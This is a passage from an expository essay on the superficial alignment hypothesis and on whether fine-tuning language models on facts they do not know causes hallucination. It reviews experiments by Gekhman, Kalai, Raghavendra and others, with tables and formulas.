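The models must have learned most of the link between instructions and suitable responses in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability a model gives to an instruction's own response with the probability it gives to another instruction's response. Llama-2-7B gave the instruction's own response a higher probability in 80.4% of cases before tuning and 77.4% after. The base model can therefore already distinguish the matching response from the other one, but it gives other continuations, such as another instruction, a higher probability than either.

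Results from narrow tasks support the same conclusion, since a model tuned only to write poems will still write a biography when asked for one. Hewitt and colleagues also reached a 24.4% win rate with Llama-2-7B without further training. They adjusted its output probabilities with three handwritten rules, which made stopping gradually more likely, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should".

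Some developers include instruction data in pretraining, which would make these findings less surprising. But OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and OLMo's results were much the same as Llama's.

FLAN, by contrast, did much worse without its instructions. But many of FLAN's target responses were a single word, such as "Yes", which shows very little about how an assistant writes, whereas a LIMA response shows nearly all of it. FLAN's tests also counted correct answers, while Hewitt and colleagues measured a judge's preferences.

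### Copying ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, measured both preferences and accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. (Ties inflate this figure, as they did for LIMA.)

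The tuned model imitated ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model also did so 13% of the time and the tuned model 81%. ChatGPT itself used a list again only 83% of the time when the team repeated the same questions. The tuned model matched ChatGPT less closely on facts, which the team tested with Natural Questions, a closed-book quiz on topics covered by Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

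| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 quiz questions answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

In one example, the question was how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Like ChatGPT, the tuned model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its answer was completely wrong.

This strongly supports the claim about format, because broad tuning transformed the style without improving factual accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about whether tuning *can* teach knowledge or abilities, because the conversations covered few of the facts in the quiz, so the models had little chance to learn them.

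The models tuned on 6,000 quiz questions improved. Those questions were meant to resemble the test without repeating it, so I expect most of the gain came from practice at giving short answers from memory.

Answer format may also explain part of the drop after broad tuning. The quiz required an exact match, so a chatty answer could fail even if it contained the right name.

### Performance that keeps rising with more examples

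*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the strongest version of the hypothesis, that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining did not provide. It cites the success of reasoning models tuned on 1,000 examples as evidence. But one of these models, s1, started from an already instruction-tuned model, and models tuned on larger datasets still did better on hard problems.

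Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found steady gains on easier tasks too. They tuned base models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ (in percent) rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66. The curve gives about 36% correct after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.09. The curve must stop holding by around 280,000 examples, where it would pass 100%.

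The team also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting improved little after the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Some of that fall may be due to longer training, because every model trained for three epochs, so more data meant more updates. Kopiczko and colleagues later showed how much a model can gain from repeated training on a small dataset.

Another comparison shows that preferences can be a poor guide to accuracy. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems after tuning on LIMA and 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 mathematics examples. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned version's 0.24% of the time.

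Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about knowledge with 100 news events that happened after the model's pretraining data ended. SFT on questions and answers about these events raised the base model's accuracy on the same questions from 8% to 65%. That could be memorization, so they also asked questions that required using the facts. For example, a model trained on the fact that Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 had to name the father of the artist with that song. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%. In a model that had already undergone SFT on multi-step questions, it rose from 27% to 55%.

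SFT can therefore add facts that a model can use, though the tuned models still made up details about the events. This refutes the claim that *all* knowledge comes from pretraining, which is how Raghavendra and colleagues state the hypothesis. Part of the dispute, however, is about wording. Zhou and colleagues wrote that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining. They also wrote that a small set of examples could "sufficiently tune" a model, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a small set brings performance to its maximum.

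### How much does tuning have to add?

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the disputed words with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score with access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, examples for tuning the model, or changes to its weights. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

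Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team searched for short ones that work, which gives an upper limit on the minimum length. They used checkpoints of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a smaller open model, from before mid-training. On their own, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs hardly helped.

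SmolLM3, the smaller model, fits the hypothesis less well. It reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of its three billion weights at 16 bits each. A program that large could replace the entire model, so the score doesn't show that the model already had the ability.

The developers' full post-training of SmolLM3 also raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training made abilities from pretraining easier to reach. The higher best score suggests that post-training also added something, although its data included GSM8K's training problems, which could account for some of the change.

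Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used their measure to show that changing a model's output layer takes a long program and achieves little, so a model may have an ability that this change doesn't bring out. This casts doubt on an earlier test in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counted as superficial only what a model gains from changes to its output layer, and found that reasoning needs more than that.

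The definition sets no threshold for a short program or a high score, as the team acknowledges, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The definition leads to a clearer conclusion about facts, which the team did not test. Suppose a model treats 1,000 towns as equally likely to be someone's birthplace. Specifying the right one takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, so 10,000 such birthplaces take about 100,000 bits, however the program is written. Facts that the model can already produce take almost no bits.

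A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider what it can produce within a realistic number of attempts. Tuning elicits a capability if the model could already produce the behaviour within that limit and now does so more often. It creates one if the model could not do so before tuning but can afterwards. SFT can do either, depending on the demonstrations. The difficulty with this criterion is that a model may hold a fact and still fail to produce it in any realistic number of attempts.

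### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared the facts models produce with the facts their internal activations reveal. They asked three instruction-tuned models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether an answer is correct. They measured knowledge by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

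One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are Gemma 2's scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
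| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The output probabilities rank three of these pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. Across all questions, the probe's score averaged 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

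For 7.2% of the questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Under Li and Liu's criterion, tuning that made the model give these answers would count as creating a capability, although the model already held the information. However, ranking answers is easier than producing them.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap using only the models' outputs on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and *knows* the fact if it can usually answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. For instance, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

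GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest of the 13 models tested, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

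The definitions create some of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. If a model passed each question 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would know only 66% of the facts. But the definitions can't explain why the gap is so much larger for rare facts, or why reversed questions were no longer harder when the models had answers to choose from.

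Writing out reasoning before answering let reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning helps models recall simple facts, but that made-up facts in the reasoning make a false final answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in ways that improve recall.

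Tuning extracts knowledge in the sense that it makes a model more likely to produce a fact it already holds when someone asks for it. FLAN's large gain on TriviaQA is hard to explain otherwise. Extraction is incomplete, however, since the models in *Inside-Out* still failed to produce facts they held after tuning. So a fact counted as unknown because a base model never produces it may be present in some form.

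*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models before and after tuning, which neither of the previous studies did. It used probes to see what information the models held and compared this with their answers. Probes could tell true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected that.

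Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models held information that distinguished the two kinds of text, but on average their answers became worse at separating them. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled examples from news texts to the tuning data. The models' judgements improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages. Tuning thus changed how the models used information they already held, which improved some judgements and worsened others.

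The changes from instruction tuning extend beyond the final layers of the network. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work that identifies those layers as critical for following instructions. But in the two models where Laubrock could follow training stage by stage, the change in how the models judged authorship came during SFT and depended on weights in the early layers.

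### Which parts of the hypothesis stand

Ordinary instruction tuning mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. Base models can produce most of the relevant facts with a suitable prompt, and broad tuning on a stronger model's answers did not add to LLaMA's factual knowledge. But SFT can also teach new facts, since models learned the news events they were trained on.

The claim about abilities is the least secure. Pretraining clearly supplies most of the ability, since a few hundred bytes can unlock school mathematics in a large model. But accuracy keeps rising with more examples, and current methods can't fully separate learning a skill from learning to use it reliably. For smaller models and harder problems, I think it is more natural to say that tuning teaches part of the skill.

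During instruction tuning, models learn format first and most easily, and a small dataset is enough to teach an assistant's manner. Tuning also affects which of its stored facts a model uses in its answers.

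## Why might copying a better-informed writer teach a model to make things up?

Instruction tuning mostly brings out facts that a model already knows, but the people who write the demonstrations rarely know which facts those are. If a contractor looks up a little-known surveyor's birthplace and writes down the correct town, fine-tuning trains the model to produce that answer even if nothing in its pretraining data mentioned the surveyor. Several researchers have argued that training on answers the model doesn't know teaches it to make up facts, even when all the answers are true.

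### Guessing what the writer could see

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2021 about behaviour cloning, which means training a model to imitate an expert's actions. SFT is behaviour cloning applied to text. The model has only the prompt and the knowledge stored in its parameters, so when the expert's words depend on a fact it lacks, the best it can do is average over the possibilities.

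Write $h$ for the hidden fact and $x$ for the response. Then

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability the model gives to each possible fact, and $P(x \mid h)$ is the probability that a writer who knew $h$ would respond with $x$. Sampling a response from $P(x)$ is equivalent to picking a possible fact at random, with probability $P(h)$, and then writing what someone who knew that fact would write, so the response presents a guess as if it were known.

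Suppose that after pretraining, the model assigns probability 0.5 to Hexham as the surveyor's birthplace, 0.3 to Ludlow and 0.2 to Wisbech. The people who write the demonstrations look such facts up, so they name the correct town 95% of the time and say they are not sure the other 5%.

| Response | Writer, if Hexham is true | Writer, if Ludlow is true | Writer, if Wisbech is true | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
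| Hexham | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Ludlow | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.285 |
| Wisbech | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

The model names a town exactly as often as the writers do. The writers are never wrong, but if the model's probabilities for the three towns are accurate, it gives a false answer 59% of the time. If it always gives its most probable response, it answers Hexham and is wrong half the time.

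A model that expressed uncertainty more often would have a higher loss. If we treat each response as a single choice, the model in the table has an average loss of 1.18. A model that responds "I'm not sure" 90% of the time, and divides the rest among the towns in the same proportions, has a loss of 3.17. Training therefore pushes towards the confident model. That model is well calibrated in the sense that its probabilities match the real chances, but a user sees only one response and can't tell from the word "Hexham" that it was a guess.

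Gao thought a developer could in principle solve this by putting everything the expert knew into the prompt. In practice, people leave too much of what they know unstated, and the model makes up whatever is missing without any warning. Differences in skill can also cause the problem. If the expert is better at mental arithmetic, a model that imitates them will use a calculator too rarely, even though both are given the same sum.

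If the writer is less informed than the model, the model learns the opposite error. It looks up facts it already has, or says "I don't know" when it could have answered. The same model can make both errors, in different subjects.

### A store of facts and a function that reads it

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied similar reasoning to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, he pictured a pretrained network as holding a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph and outputs predictions. When a demonstration answers a question about the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains that fact, the function learns to output what is stored. But if the demonstration names the spin-off film about Han Solo and the film is missing from the graph, the function learns to answer anyway.

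The title is *Solo*, which a model could guess from the wording of the question alone. Training would then reinforce this kind of guessing.

Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was. The larger model has learned more facts, so its answers are more likely to include some that the smaller model has not learned. Alpaca's frequent hallucinations are consistent with this prediction but do not confirm it.

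Goldberg, whose essay largely restates Schulman's talk, limits the argument to questions that the model must answer truthfully from its own knowledge. It doesn't apply to summarizing a supplied text, because the prompt contains everything the model needs, or to writing a story, where invention is welcome. When the model must answer from its own knowledge, SFT strengthens the link between question and answer whether or not the model has already learned the fact, and the developer can't easily tell the two cases apart.

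Goldberg adds that a model copying ChatGPT's answers also copies its refusals. The model may then decline questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT could not.

### Does the habit spread?

Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", but only the first half follows from the loss, which is that SFT pushes a model towards answers it has no grounds for. Goldberg accepts that it does no harm if the model just memorises that one surveyor came from Hexham, but it is harmful if the model learns a general habit, such as naming a plausible town whenever someone asks for a birthplace.

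If a model already knows the facts in its demonstrations, it can fit them equally well by recalling the stored answers or by giving any answer that suits the question. If it doesn't know the facts, only the second behaviour fits, unless the model memorises each fact individually. Which of these it learns depends on how easily it learns each, and that can't be determined by reasoning about the loss. Removing the unknown facts would not completely solve the problem, because a dataset of known facts has no examples of what to do when the model doesn't know the answer.

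Commenters on Goldberg's essay raised a related objection. Schulman treats the store as fixed, which might be reasonable if fine-tuning changed only a small part of the network. But developers often update all the weights, and then training can add *Solo* to the store. One commenter compared this to pretraining, which people don't usually say teaches models to lie.

SFT can store new facts, as the objection says, and Raghavendra and colleagues later showed this with news events. But that only addresses the worry about the training questions. Before the model stored the surveyor's birthplace, it may still have learned to guess confidently, and it will be asked about many other surveyors. The comparison with pretraining doesn't help the objection much either, because pretraining also teaches the model to imitate writers who know things it does not. Gao's averaging applies there too, and Gao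 thought it already explained hallucinations in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### The InstructGPT figures

Another reader objected that in the InstructGPT paper, the model trained with SFT alone hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the models trained further with reinforcement learning. If SFT teaches models to make things up and reinforcement learning corrects this, the SFT model should have hallucinated more than both.

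The hallucination rates in the first row below come from OpenAI's announcement and are pooled over three model sizes. The other rows come from Ouyang and colleagues and give the largest models' results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with six solved examples in the prompt.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on customers' prompts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
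| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

The paper's own text gives InstructGPT a hallucination rate of 21%, still well above the rate for SFT. Another reader replied that the paper's charts for each model size show SFT hallucinating less only at the largest size. That is hard to reconcile with a pooled gap of nine points, unless the three sizes contributed very different numbers of responses.

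The better reply is that these rates count only details added to a text the user had supplied, in tasks such as summarization. In these tasks, the demonstration writer and the model see the same text, so in Gao's terms there is little or no hidden $h$. Goldberg excluded such requests from the argument for this reason. We would therefore expect a large drop after SFT, since the writer has no advantage over the model. This does not explain why reinforcement learning then raised the rate. One possible reason is that the contractors put helpfulness before truthfulness in their rankings, which may have rewarded extra detail.

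TruthfulQA comes closer to the disputed case, because the model has to answer from memory. Reinforcement learning improved results a great deal, as Schulman and Goldberg would expect. SFT hardly changed the share of answers that were both true and informative, and in OpenAI's pooled scores it lowered that share slightly, from 0.224 to 0.206. But SFT cut the largest model's share of false answers from about 72% to 49%, mostly because more of its answers were true but uninformative, which would not happen if the model had simply learned to make up answers. Still, misconceptions are a poor test of unknown facts, since pretraining data often contains both the myth and its correction. The InstructGPT results neither confirm nor refute the imitation argument.

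### Errors without a better-informed writer

In a more recent paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination starts earlier, in pretraining, and would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

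Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. Half the test statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, then

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

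For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if it were large, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. So where a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, it will generate some false ones.

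Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model can only know the ones it has read. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it will lack using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

None of this requires a writer who knows more than the model. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines hallucination by what is in the training data, without separately considering whether a statement is true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia.

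Hallucination isn't inevitable, however. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, although it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues therefore give a second explanation, based on how developers grade models, for why guessing persists after post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. If a model has a 50% chance of being right about Hexham, guessing scores half a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is nine points, so the same guess has an expected score of −4.

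Kalai and colleagues prove that the incentive exists, but they do not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from it.

The two accounts share some mathematics. The theory of Kalai and colleagues includes a fixed chance that the training text answers a question rather than saying "I don't know", which plays the same role as the writers' 95% above. But the accounts differ on the source of the errors. In the imitation argument, even a true answer can teach the model to make things up if the model doesn't know it, so the remedy is to fit the answers to the model or train it on its own attempts. In Kalai and colleagues' 2025 account, the errors are present before instruction tuning starts, and the main remedy is to change the grading.

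Gao, Schulman and Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to reduce fabrication, because made-up answers would earn bad scores. But if "I don't know" scores just as badly, guessing is no worse than abstaining. Goldberg suggested avoiding this problem by giving a correct answer a high score, abstaining a modest one and an error a strongly negative one, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues later proposed for benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues also reprint a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning than before, when the match was good.

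### What the imitation argument predicts

If the argument is right, a model tuned on facts it did not already know should give confident false answers to other questions it cannot answer more often than a model tuned on the same number of known facts. The effect should grow with the share of unknown facts in the training data, and a controlled test published in 2024 varied that share. Checking the training answers for accuracy should not prevent the effect.

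The same dataset should also affect models differently depending on what they already know. Answers from a large model should do more harm to a small model that lacks the facts than to one that has them, and demonstrations that say "I don't know" should make the better-informed model withhold more of what it knows. Summaries of a supplied text should be affected little. If hallucination came only from pretraining and grading, it should depend on how often a fact appeared in the pretraining text and on how developers score guesses. Swapping known facts for unknown ones in the tuning data should then make little difference.

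This argument explains why a model might learn to guess when it doesn't know a fact, but not why it would lose facts it already knew. A model that guesses in such cases could still correctly place Milan in Italy. If tuning on unknown facts also makes it place Milan in Greece, something other than imitating a better-informed writer must be the cause.

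## Do experiments show that training on unknown facts causes hallucination?

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of controlled experiment needed to test the imitation argument. They fine-tuned one base model on equal-sized sets of short factual questions, with a different share of facts unknown to the model in each set. The more of the unknown facts the model learned, the more often it was wrong afterwards. However, nearly all the extra errors were about facts the base model had known. The result is therefore better evidence that training on unknown facts damages existing knowledge than that it teaches a model to invent answers. Other experiments tested invention more directly.

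### Four degrees of knowing a fact

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of Wikidata facts converted into questions with fixed wording, such as "Where is Paris located?" The base model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of the five sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

To test whether PaLM knew a fact, the team prompted it with four solved examples of the same type followed by the question, using ten different sets of examples in turn. For each set, they recorded one greedy answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million across the dataset. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

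| Category | Rule | Example | Correct answer | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | 17% |
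| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | 36% |

With some sets of examples, PaLM wrongly named Belmopan, the national capital, as the capital of Belize's Toledo District. The team used ten sets because this fact would have counted as known with one set and unknown with another.

The models do seem not to know most of the facts labelled Unknown. After tuning, they answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, whichever category of facts they were trained on. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so it could have rejected good answers, but when the team checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were plainly wrong. The other 10 were rewordings or were more or less precise than the reference answer. The *Inside-Out* study later found that a model may still hold some trace of a fact it never produces.

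The team also considered using made-up facts, which a model certainly hasn't seen. They decided against this because pairing a real person with a false birthplace might overwrite something the model knows, and facts about invented people would represent only a small part of what is new to a model in practice.

### Changing only the share of unknown facts

Every training set had 6,142 examples, drawn from 12 types of question in the same proportions. The sets differed only in their share of Unknown facts, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The team removed any training example that shared a person, place or other name with the test set, so that a model could not learn a test answer during tuning.

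They trained each model for 50 epochs, by which time it answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its accuracy at early stopping, the point where accuracy on a separate development set peaks. The peak came after five to ten epochs.

PaLM learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At early stopping, it answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Test accuracy was lower when the training set contained more unknown facts, however long training lasted, and the gap widened with further training.

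That result could also come from having fewer known facts, since a set with more unknown facts has fewer known ones. The team therefore deleted the unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the unknown examples had been neither useful nor harmful. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full sets did clearly worse than those trained only on the known examples, and the difference grew with the share of unknown facts. Training for 50 epochs on known facts alone did little damage, so long training is not enough to explain the decline.

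### The regression, with numbers

To put a size on the effect, the team recorded three things after every epoch of every run: the test accuracy, the number of known training facts the model had learned ($K$) and the number of unknown ones it had learned ($U$). With $N$ for the size of the training set, the line that fits these results best is

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{K}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{U}{N}$$

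A linear regression on the numbers of known and unknown facts a model has learned accounts for 86% of the variation in its accuracy. Learning a known fact raises accuracy about as much as learning an unknown fact lowers it.

Suppose half the facts in a training set are known to the model and half are unknown. If the model has learned, say, 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones at early stopping, then $K/N$ is 0.45 and $U/N$ is 0.05. After 50 epochs it has learned all the facts, and both fractions are 0.5.

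| Stage | $K/N$ | $U/N$ | Accuracy from the formula | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 0.45 | 0.05 | 39.8% | 43.0% |
| After 50 epochs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 36.4% | 38.8% |

The formula predicts a fall of 3.4 points, and the measured fall was 4.2. It predicts the model's actual accuracy less well. Even if the model had learned every known fact and no unknown ones, the formula would give only 40.6%, below the measured 43.0%. For a model that has learned a set made up entirely of unknown facts, it gives 28.6%, but the measured figure was 25.8%. The linear formula summarizes the direction and rough size of the effect fairly well, but I wouldn't use it to predict the accuracy of a particular model.

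### Which answers went wrong

The team also trained models on sets of examples from a single category, and on a set with the categories in their natural proportions. Each set had 6,142 examples. The last two columns show accuracy on test facts that the base model knew well or fairly well.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test facts, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown test facts, 50 epochs |
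|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

The model trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions right at early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Before tuning, PaLM had answered these questions correctly with all ten sets of examples. This drop is factual forgetting as defined earlier, although Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model may still hold a fact it has stopped producing.

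The experiment could hardly have detected an increase in invented answers. The training answers were all names, places and the like, never "I don't know", so the tuned models answered every test question. When the base model lacked the fact, nearly every tuned model gave a false answer, whatever it had been trained on. The team therefore defines hallucination as failing on a question the base model could answer, and uses lower accuracy as a proxy for it. This differs from the imitation argument's prediction that a model will invent an answer where it might have admitted ignorance.

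One result does fit the idea that a habit learned on some questions spreads to others. Gekhman and colleagues kept seven types of question out of the training data, such as who founded a company or who wrote a book. They dropped five others that were too close to the training types. (Where someone died may be easier to guess if you know where they were born.) Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by up to 6 points on the seven new types and up to 14 on the familiar ones. In the corresponding regression, the coefficients were 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. Learning where an obscure place is located can therefore make a model worse at identifying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to give answers with no basis in its stored knowledge, but general damage to that knowledge would produce the same result in this test.

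### The best training facts were half-known

Although unknown facts do harm, training on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training on HighlyKnown facts, the best-known category. Accuracy at early stopping was 43.6% with MaybeKnown facts and 40.5% with HighlyKnown facts.

Most of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% compared with 60.1%. Most of the rest came from WeaklyKnown questions, where it was 12.1% compared with 9.0%. The two models were almost equally accurate on HighlyKnown questions. A model trained only on easy facts apparently gets no practice producing facts it recalls unreliably. Even though the natural mix included unknown facts, it did as well as the MaybeKnown set at early stopping, with 43.5% accuracy, but it lost more accuracy with further training.

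This finding complicates the advice to train only on facts the model already knows, because a very strict threshold for "known" would exclude the most useful examples. It is also evidence against the stronger versions of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Every training set used the same question and short-answer format, but the choice of facts changed how much of its knowledge the model could use.

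### Other models and shorter training

The study was limited to one model and very short answers, with no other tasks mixed in. The clearest damage came after 50 epochs, while developers often train for three to five. The main experiment did show the same pattern when repeated with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the PaLM result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on well-known facts kept out of training fell by about 15 points when the training data contained unknown facts, and stayed stable when it contained none.

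The length of training matters more in practice, because most developers could ignore harm that appeared only after dozens of epochs. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found serious damage after three epochs. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them by continuing its pretraining on reworded biographies. Half of these 2,000 people supplied known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half supplied the test questions. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

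When all four types of fact in the fine-tuning data were known, the model answered 54.9% of the test questions about birth years correctly. This fell to 25.2% when the team swapped in new people for the birth-year questions and left the other three types alone. The same swap for universities lowered accuracy on university questions from 44.2% to 17.9%. Accuracy on the other types of question fell much less. With unknown birth years, for example, accuracy on death years fell from 65.0% to 61.8%. A version with real facts from EntityQuestions showed the same pattern, and the model lost an average of about 37% of its accuracy on the affected type.

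"Known" is a loose label here, because the model's pretraining included biographies of the test people, but even at its best it answered only around half of the questions correctly. The comparison is still fair, since both models were pretrained on the same biographies.

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts within one type from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training data, accuracy declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply once unknown facts made up the majority. When they deleted the known facts, accuracy fell severely even with few unknown ones. A handful of unknown birth years alone can thus do more harm than a larger number mixed with known ones. Some of this may be because the model trained on fewer questions about birth years, but accuracy on a separate set of real-world questions also fell faster when the known facts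 were deleted.

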